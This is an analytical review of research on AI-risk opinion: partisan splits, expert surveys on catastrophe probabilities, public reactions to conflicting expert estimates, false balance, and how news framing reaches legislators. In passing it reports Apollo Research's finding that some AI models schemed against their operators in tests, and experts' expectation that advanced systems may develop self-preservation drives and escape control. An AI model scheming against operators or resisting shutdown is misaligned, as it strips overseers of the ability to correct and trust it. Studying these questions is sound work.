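Party differences over AI risk could arise without party cues. People who distrust large companies or favour regulation may apply those beliefs to AI, and such people are more common in some parties than in others. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. Respondents who expected AI to replace workers wanted policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These views aligned with people's existing political preferences.

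A survey in Germany and the United States similarly found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four kinds of AI moderation it covered, including safety measures and reducing bias. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes this as consistent with party cues, because it matches what those parties' leaders say. But a Green voter may have chosen the party because of the same values that make moderation appealing.

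Existing beliefs are a good explanation for the gap in support for regulation, since Democrats generally want more regulation of business than Republicans do. But they don't explain well why Republicans went from being the more worried party in 2023 to the less worried one in 2026, because Republicans' basic views on business and government are unlikely to have changed enough in three years.

Cues from Trump would explain the reversal, but Democrats may simply fear AI more because his administration will oversee it, whatever he says about it. Job worries may also have contributed. Annenberg found that 50 percent of employed Democrats feared losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans, and Axios noted that younger voters, who lean Democratic, are especially anxious about entry-level work.

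A change of president would help to separate these explanations. If people are reacting to who holds power, Democrats should become less worried and Republicans more worried again under a Democrat who kept Trump's AI policies. If young Democrats are worried mainly about finding work, such a change should make little difference to them.

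## How do people react when experts disagree about AI danger?

People who distrust politicians on AI can turn to scientists instead, but scientists disagree too. They disagree most about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and less about whether governments should do more to prevent one. The few tests of how the public reacts to opposing arguments about AI are small, and their results conflict. One possible reason is that the same two expert estimates should worry someone who thought the risk was tiny and reassure someone who thought it was large.

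### How likely is a catastrophe, and how soon?

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 people who had estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Even without the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers, the estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher puts the chance at one in twenty, or that the average estimate is about one in six.

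Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. That is good evidence against the charge that one loaded phrase created the result, but it doesn't show how Dietterich and the thousands of others who didn't respond would have answered.

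Public disputes usually feature people from the far ends of this range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who has put it below 1 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could agree with Williams about everything else and still give a much lower number.

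Two other surveys used more precisely defined outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). The table shows how much the experts' answers depend on what counts as a catastrophe.

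| Source | Outcome | By when | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk, using the 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
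| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

One expert could give all of these answers without contradiction. A reader who sees "5 percent" in one article and "21.5 percent" in another may think the experts disagree when they have answered different questions.

The second row also shows that disagreement about speed alone can lead experts to different estimates of the overall risk. Suppose two experts accept both of its figures, 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress, and ignore anything in between. The one who is 90 percent sure progress will be slow should put the overall risk at 2.8 percent, and the one who is 90 percent sure it will be rapid should put it at 9.2 percent.

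On timing, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. Those dates show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with each other. As a rough guide to that disagreement, Field found that 42 percent of his 111 experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about its timing, and so about whether this year's legislature needs to deal with it.

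### Which risks matter, and what should be done?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent) were more common answers, and no single concern dominated. The paper concludes that a few powerful voices have given extreme threats too much prominence in public debate.

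The 3.4 percent figure probably understates concern about losing control of AI. The survey separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to the 3.4 percent gives about 10 percent, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. Researchers can also take a risk seriously without worrying about it most, like the voters who thought extinction likely but named other issues as their top two.

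The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned also saw many dangers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 AI risks they rated at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as before. They expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers or countries, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own, so they may have disagreed more at the start.

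The main difference between experts and the public is that experts are more hopeful about AI. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had 119 academics and 1,110 members of the public judge scenarios such as AI deciding legal cases. The academics saw lower risks and greater benefits. But the two groups can agree on what the harms are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the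 use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage was 62 percent, compared with 35 percent for the public.

The views that readers hear also depend on which experts a journalist calls. McClain and colleagues found that 63 percent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Newspapers that draw most of their sources from the industry, as *The New York Times* did in early 2024, will probably make experts look more trusting of companies than they are.

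There is more agreement about what to do, at least in general terms. In McClain and colleagues' surveys, 56 percent of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Two-thirds of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. This agreement may not extend to specific proposals, since people who want "more regulation" may have different laws in mind.

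Field's survey shows how easily a reporter could make the same experts seem united or divided. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Since these add up to 120 percent, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

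### What lies behind the disagreement

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The first view was more common among those who knew little about AI safety research. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than humans) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the concept well.

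Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they have not encountered the arguments. That is plausible, but people who already fear AI also have more reason to study its dangers. His sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Because these researchers know the terms and worry a great deal, they could produce much of the correlation even though they are a small group.

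Field's experts also barely changed their views after each read one of four short passages, which included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a baseline news article that did not mention extinction. No passage had a clearly different effect from the others. Only 87 people remained by that stage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result fits the op-ed experiments, in which elites changed their views less than the general public did.

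*Why They Disagree* examines in more detail what divides optimists and pessimists on existential risk. It used language models to find the premises on which opposing arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast first diverged. About 40 percent of these premises were claims about causes, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent were claims about present facts and 11 percent were value judgements. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

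If experts disagree about the facts rather than about how much human survival matters, evidence could eventually narrow the dispute. But podcast guests often leave their values unstated, and the researchers, who tried to reconstruct missing premises, may not have recovered them all. A news report that says only that "experts disagree" leaves all of this out, so its readers can do little except decide whom to trust.

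### Adding counterarguments

The most suggestive evidence on public reactions comes from a series of polls that AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes as "small and scrappy". About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read an argument that AI was dangerous, and then estimated the chance again.

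When the argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the largest round, which had no counterarguments, 15 percent lowered their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. The rise without counterarguments is less certain. In a group of 500, it amounts to roughly 100 people going up and 75 going down, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. AI Impacts also changed the page between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the results.

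Individual answers were often strange. One dummy argument consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on the post offered a good explanation. The argument mentioned experts who gave extinction a chance of, for example, 5 percent, but the participants' own average was 24 percent and their median was 11 percent, so a figure meant to alarm them was lower than most of their starting estimates. About 45 people saw each argument, which is too few to trust the exact ranking. Still, people who cite the researchers' median to show that extinction is a serious possibility may be addressing an audience that already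 thinks it more likely.

Opposing messages do not always cancel out. In experiments on urban growth and a hate group's rally, published in 2007, Chong and Druckman found that equally strong opposing frames tended to offset each other, while a strong frame had more influence than a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. In Bingaman and colleagues' study of AI, participants who read both a hopeful and a frightening sentence responded much like those who read neither. But in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a balanced statement about jobs still raised demand for political intervention, though by less than a purely pessimistic one.

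The kind of opposition may explain the difference. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' study warned of job losses but also promised new jobs, and a reader can believe both. The counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls challenged the warning itself. In the weighted sum, a promised benefit adds something else to weigh, while a successful rebuttal makes the danger look less bad or less likely.

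### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a live audience that also heard objections. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to Harvard in March 2026 to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions afterward.

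Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, one-third raised their estimate of the risk and 7 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who said they had known only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 60 percent raising them and nobody lowering them. Of the ten people who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

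At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as it came up, but the counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls went unanswered. Who speaks last may matter more than whether people hear both sides. A poll could easily test this by adding replies to the counterarguments.

The event itself is weak evidence for that explanation, because it had no control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if those who left or lost interest were less convinced, the increase is too large. The audience had also chosen to attend, and began with an average estimate about three times as high as that of the AI researchers in 2023. (The question told them to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably accounts for some of that.)

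The drop among experts is based on only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before, so that only the objections were new to them. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so being persuaded may have changed how much some people thought they had known beforehand.

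### One dispute, opposite reactions

Suppose a reader learns that one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. She has no idea who is right, so she gives half the weight to her own earlier estimate and a quarter to each expert:

new estimate = 0.5 × own estimate + 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 1%

The result depends on where she began.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
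|---|---|---|
| 24% | 17.25% | Falls by 6.75 points |
| 11% | 10.75% | Hardly changes |
| 2% | 6.25% | Rises by 4.25 points |

The experts' average is 10.5 percent, so people who start above that become less worried and those who start below it become more worried. Someone whose estimate matched the average in the AI Impacts polls would find the dispute reassuring, while someone at the median would barely react. A researcher who measured only the average change in a mixed audience might conclude that the dispute had no effect, even though it had moved many people in opposite directions.

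The result also depends on the type of averaging. A reader who thinks in ratios sees the step from 1 to 2 percent as equal to the step from 10 to 20, so she would combine the numbers by multiplying instead of adding. This would give the sceptical expert much more influence on her. With the same weights, she would go from 24 to about 10 percent, or from 2 to about 3 percent.

Both calculations assume that readers trust the two experts equally, but often they won't. In a 2011 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans fictional scientists' credentials and their conclusions on climate change, nuclear waste or gun laws. People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion fitted their values. If the reader who began at 24 percent gives all of the experts' half of the weight to the pessimist, and the reader who began at 2 percent gives it all to the optimist,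 they end up at 22 percent and 1.5 percent. Each can now name an expert who agrees, and the gap between them has narrowed only from 22 points to 20.5.

Nobody has tested whether people combine experts' estimates of AI risk in any of these ways. Researchers could do this by asking participants for their own estimate, then randomly assigning them to see a pessimistic expert's estimate, an optimistic expert's estimate, both or neither. They could then analyse participants whose initial estimates were high separately from those whose initial estimates were low.

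### False balance and scientific dissent

Readers may also take the disagreement itself to mean that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, and that nothing needs to be done until someone finds out. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on climate change and other environmental problems.

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, made the best-known case that false balance had distorted climate news. It examined 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, though scientists overwhelmingly held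 the first view.

In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler tested how reading one expert comment from each side of a question affects people's sense of expert agreement. All his participants saw how many economists on a panel took each side, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which the panel mostly agreed from questions on which it was divided. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. This happened even though they had seen the full count, so a newspaper that quotes both sides may not be able to correct the misleading impression just by printing the numbers.

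In a survey experiment with Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on several kinds of scientific uncertainty. Telling people that experts disagree had mostly negative effects, such as making the science seem less credible, while telling them about technical uncertainty, such as the range around an estimate, had positive effects or none.

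Gustafson and Rice's distinction is useful for reporting on AI because journalists can often describe the same facts either way. A journalist can write that experts are fighting over whether AI will kill everyone, or that most researchers put the chance between 0 and 70 percent, with half putting it at 5 percent or more. If AI resembles the subjects in the review, the second version should damage readers' trust less.

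Koehler's result seems likely to carry over to AI. A televised debate between someone at 99 percent and someone below 1 percent leaves out nearly everybody in between, and viewers would probably remember the two guests better than a caption about the median. Aklin and Urpelainen's finding is harder to apply. Climate sceptics usually denied there was a man-made problem to solve. An AI expert who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent is a sceptic by the standards of this debate, but a 1 percent chance that everyone dies would still justify expensive precautions. The public may not realise this if they hear only that one expert thinks the other is exaggerating.

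### Is there a consensus on AI to communicate?

Climate campaigners have often tried to counter false balance by telling people that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on messages like this about climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's perception of agreement among scientists by about 0.55 standard deviations, but moved people's own beliefs toward the consensus by only 0.12.

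Supporters of consensus messages argue that perceiving a consensus changes people's beliefs, and that their support for policy then changes too. Critics doubt that policy support follows. When Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested a consensus message in 27 countries, it slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it but had no direct effect on support for public action. Kahan argues that years of publicity for the 97 percent figure did little to reduce the division between American parties. Many people learn something true from these messages, but the messages seem to be a weak way to build support for a law.

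For AI, the larger problem is that researchers have no 97 percent consensus to publicize on whether it is likely to cause a catastrophe. Giving equal time to an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and one who puts it at 1 percent is not false balance in the Boykoffs' sense, since both estimates are well within the normal range. An even debate on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk at all would be closer to false balance, because 77 percent of the experts in Field's survey said they should be. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But just one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer, so these figures could not support a slogan as the climate research did.

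The 2023 statement on extinction, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed, resembles a consensus message. It shows that concern is respectable, but readers can't tell from a list of signatures what share of experts agreed, or how many saw the statement and chose not to sign.

People who ask several chatbots to settle the disagreement may now come away wrongly believing that experts more or less agree on a 10 percent chance of extinction. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey's question about extinction to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model at the top of the price range answered about 13 percent, compared with 7 percent at the bottom. Kauk thinks the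 answers probably echo what people have written about AI, including published surveys of experts.

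## How do media frames reach legislators and officials?

Legislators and officials learn about AI from the news they follow and from staff, advocates, constituents, colleagues and polls. Research on other subjects suggests that news coverage changes what politicians talk about more easily than what they enact. Two studies have looked for this kind of influence in the case of AI. In one, American state legislators showed about as much interest in a story about AI as in expert information. In the other, members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public posted more about it, and in weeks when *The New York Times* published more about it. Neither study measured what politicians believed or how they voted.

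### From the news to the office

Politicians follow the news so closely that Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, call them "true news addicts." Coverage also matters, they write, because politicians use the media to send messages to one another and treat coverage as a sign of what voters care about. Politicians act on that belief whether or not it is correct. An article on AI risk could therefore influence a minister even if it persuaded none of its other readers.

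However, politicians are more interested in statistics and public opinion than in news stories. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg tested which kinds of information attract elected and aspiring politicians, and those two drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. This suggests that a news story is more likely to get their attention if it includes a statistic or a poll.

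Few legislators have staff who can check what they read about AI. García Martínez (2025) writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. She works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Several of the people she met said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

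Advocates also take news coverage into these offices. García Martínez usually brings recent articles about AI risk to her meetings, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them. The articles explain the danger and are also evidence of public interest in it. She often mentions a report in *The Times* on Apollo Research's finding that some AI models could scheme against their operators in tests. An MP who hears about the research this way is getting an advocate's summary of a journalist's summary, and will probably remember the scheming better than the test conditions.

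She uses polls in a similar way. ControlAI worked with YouGov on a survey in which 79 percent of British respondents supported creating an AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. An advocate naturally presents the results that best support her case, and neither figure shows how AI ranks against voters' other concerns.

Constituents can also raise the subject, and ControlAI has an online tool that helps them email their MPs. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the campaign's statement, which refers to the risk of extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), she says recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents were writing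 in.

American research also suggests that legislators influence one another. Adam Zelizer met with about 75 legislators in a southern state and randomly varied the information they received about real bills. According to the Niskanen Center, legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues and followed when those colleagues changed position. If legislators do the same on AI, an article that persuades one respected committee member may matter more than one that dozens of legislators skim.

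García Martínez's account is first-hand, but she wants the campaign to succeed, and people who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who don't. Her account is better evidence of what happened in the meetings than of why it happened. Politicians were also responding to other things, and she mentions sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development.

### When coverage changes politicians' priorities

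Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much the media influence politicians. Of 19 studies that Walgrave and Van Aelst compared, about eight found a strong effect on the political agenda, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. More than thirty further studies appeared between 2005 and 2015, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*.

Some earlier studies found that government action influenced media coverage. Jack Walker showed in 1977 that *The New York Times* had followed the Senate's work on three safety laws instead of prompting it. John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that the media mostly report what government is already doing. In a 1983 experiment, however, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues found that after policymakers watched a television news report, they considered its subject more important and government action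 more urgent.

Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that both sides can be right, because the media's influence depends on the circumstances. The table applies five of the conditions they discuss to two dangers of AI. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Coverage has more influence when | Sexual deepfakes | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| People would hardly notice the problem without the media | Partly true, since victims notice | True |
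| The issue is new to politicians | Mostly true | True |
| The coverage is negative | True | Mostly true |
| One public body is clearly responsible | Often true | Not true |
| The coverage defines the problem clearly and points to a solution | Often true | Rarely true |

Coverage of losing control of AI should therefore attract politicians' attention but seldom prompt a particular body to act. A minister who reads about deepfakes can propose making them a crime, but has no obvious first step after reading that AI might one day escape human control, especially if the article also quotes someone who thinks it won't. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what action to take, and she has since tried to suggest next steps earlier in her briefings.

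Coverage also has the most influence when all the main outlets focus on an issue, frame it similarly and keep returning to it. Walgrave and Van Aelst say this hardly ever happens outside a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had some features of a crisis, but the leading outlets have never agreed on a single frame for AI.

Election campaigns weaken the media's influence further. Parties flood journalists with statements and events, so the news tends to follow the candidates' agenda. A newspaper story about data centres in October 2026, for example, may have reflected what midterm candidates had already decided to talk about.

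### Why laws change less than speeches

Walgrave and Van Aelst distinguish between symbolic and substantial political agendas. The symbolic agenda consists of speeches, press statements, debates and other ways for politicians to show that they care, while the substantial agenda consists of laws, budgets and rules. All the studies in their review that found a strong media effect measured symbolic agendas, and research on public budgets found no link with media coverage.

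A minister can give a speech within a day of a front-page story. To pass a law, the government has to find time in the legislature, agree on a text and win enough votes, and by then journalists have usually moved on. A speech may also reassure the public, which removes some of the pressure to do more. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect quick reactions to be mostly symbolic and substantial ones to be slow. Committee hearings fall between the two, because they take more work than a speech and can produce evidence for a bill but don't have to change any rule.

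American legislators have introduced many more AI bills than they have passed. The number introduced in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, without producing a comprehensive AI law. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14, or about 7 percent, according to Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. By 2025 there were roughly 1,000 state bills. One list of those that would regulate private companies' AI in general had 56 entries in July, of which six had passed, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group that disputes claims of excessive state regulation. A governor can also veto a bill that passes, as California's did with SB 1047 in 2024. The number of bills introduced is therefore a better measure of legislators' attention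 to AI than of their action on it. These figures don't show unusual resistance to AI laws, since most bills on any subject fail.

The ControlAI campaign shows that an issue can get considerable attention from legislators without becoming law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the campaign had the support of more than 125 British lawmakers. ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, but its report on its own impact is not neutral evidence of what caused them.

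In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would have required a minister to report on possible AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* calls this the first time the British Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, though MPs had not yet debated the amendment when that assessment appeared. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, separately introduced a private member's bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Signatures, debates and draft bills may help lead to a law, but they don't bind any AI developer.

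### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

The best experimental evidence on AI and legislators comes from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages and registered their plans in advance.

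The messages combined three types of content with two issue frames. One type told a story, another gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the third, the control, only described the organisation and linked to its website. The frame stressed either technological competition or AI's ethical implications. One ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and one competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. All the messages invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

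Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They found that, compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. The small difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better. Whether the message stressed competition or ethics made no clear difference in either party.

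An increase of about 30 percent sounds large, but its practical importance depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. Schiff and Schiff's abstract and their public summary give only the relative increases. If they divided the offices equally, each type of content went to about 2,400, and an increase of 28 percent would stand out clearly from chance only if at least about 4.5 percent of the control group had engaged. Suppose the rate was 5 percent:

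| Message | Offices engaged per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Organisation's background | 50 |
| Expert information | 64 |
| Story | 67 |

In that case, 1,000 emails with a story would have won the attention of 17 more offices than 1,000 without one. That gain is still worthwhile for an advocate, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If the control rate was 15 percent, the gain would have been 51 offices.

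Some of the increase may have little to do with how persuasive the content was. The control message linked only to an organisation's website, which is less tempting than a story about a wrongful arrest. Staff may also have done much of the clicking. Someone who clicks may be curious, hostile or looking for material to use against a bill, so a click shows that the message got some attention, but not that the reader believed it.

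Changing a legislator's vote is even harder, because one who accepts the message must still weigh it against party leaders, donors and other bills. In a similar experiment on climate change, researchers invited politicians in six Western countries to a webinar. Invitations from a climate scientist that stressed short-term policy effects increased interest in the event, but did not lead to more policy commitments.

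Stories may not help on every subject. Penn State researchers found that personal stories could make lawmakers more likely to notice emails about substance use (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). But in four large email trials on climate change, American policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often after a plain message than after messages that used emotional language, stressed numbers or appealed to what others were doing.

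Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience with AI policy. Advocates who measure success by clicks may therefore spend most of their time on well-staffed legislatures, although the others probably need the information more. None of the messages was about existential risk. All of them came from a think tank, so the experiment is evidence about advocates who use the kinds of stories found in the news, not about what happens when legislators read those stories in a newspaper.

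### Does the public lead Congress?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff also studied influence on Congress, using posts on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keywords to sort them into three frames: innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries.

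He first compared activity within the same week. The table shows how much more members of Congress posted on each topic when the public or the *Times* was one standard deviation more active on it, with p-values in brackets.

| Topic | When the public posted more | When the *Times* published more |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% (0.003) | +13.1% (0.024) |
| Innovation and the economy | +20.2% (0.015) | +18.0% (0.012) |
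| Ethics | +13.1% (0.149) | +13.6% (0.079) |
| International competition | +3.7% (0.733) | +3.7% (0.736) |

Schiff concludes that the public influences how much attention Congress gives to AI, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. He finds no clear sign that public discussion of AI ethics led members of Congress to discuss ethics more.

The contrast between economics and ethics is weaker than it looks. The estimate for ethics is positive and about two-thirds as large as the one for innovation, and the gap is well within the range of chance. Congress averaged only about two posts on ethics a week, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half by the end of the period, so something had drawn members' attention to it.

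The keyword method also works badly for the *Times*, because a long article is likely to contain a word from each list whatever its main subject. The method counted about 90 percent of *Times* articles as using the innovation frame. The last column is therefore better evidence about the amount of coverage than about its framing.

Same-week figures can't show whether Congress or the public moved first. Schiff also ran the comparison in reverse and found that the public posted only 2.4 percent more when Congress was unusually active. Much of the difference between the two results may reflect how often each group posts rather than one-way influence. Congress averaged about seven posts a week, so a few extra posts are a large percentage increase, while the public averaged more than 31,000. The p-values in the two directions were almost the same (0.003 and 0.002), as one would expect if both results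 reflected a single correlation.

To study the order of events, Schiff used a lead-and-lag model called vector autoregression. In simplified form, it predicts each week's congressional posts like this:

Congress this week = a × Congress in the past two weeks + b × the public in the past two weeks + c × the *Times* in the past two weeks + unexplained change

The public is said to lead Congress if past public posts help predict congressional posts after the model accounts for what Congress and the *Times* were already doing. Past public posts did help, accounting for about 9 or 10 percent of the variation in congressional posts. Past congressional posts did little to predict the public's. The *Times* may have led Congress slightly, but the margin of error included no effect.

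Leading in this sense means that one thing usually happens first and helps predict another, which doesn't establish cause. Suppose a company releases a striking AI product on a Friday. Thousands of people post about it that evening, but a senator's staff take until the following week to draft and approve a statement. The public would lead Congress in the data even if nobody in the senator's office had seen a public post. The model can rule out some explanations, such as Congress continuing a trend of its own, but not an outside event that affects the two groups at different speeds. Schiff warns that his methods can only hint at causation.

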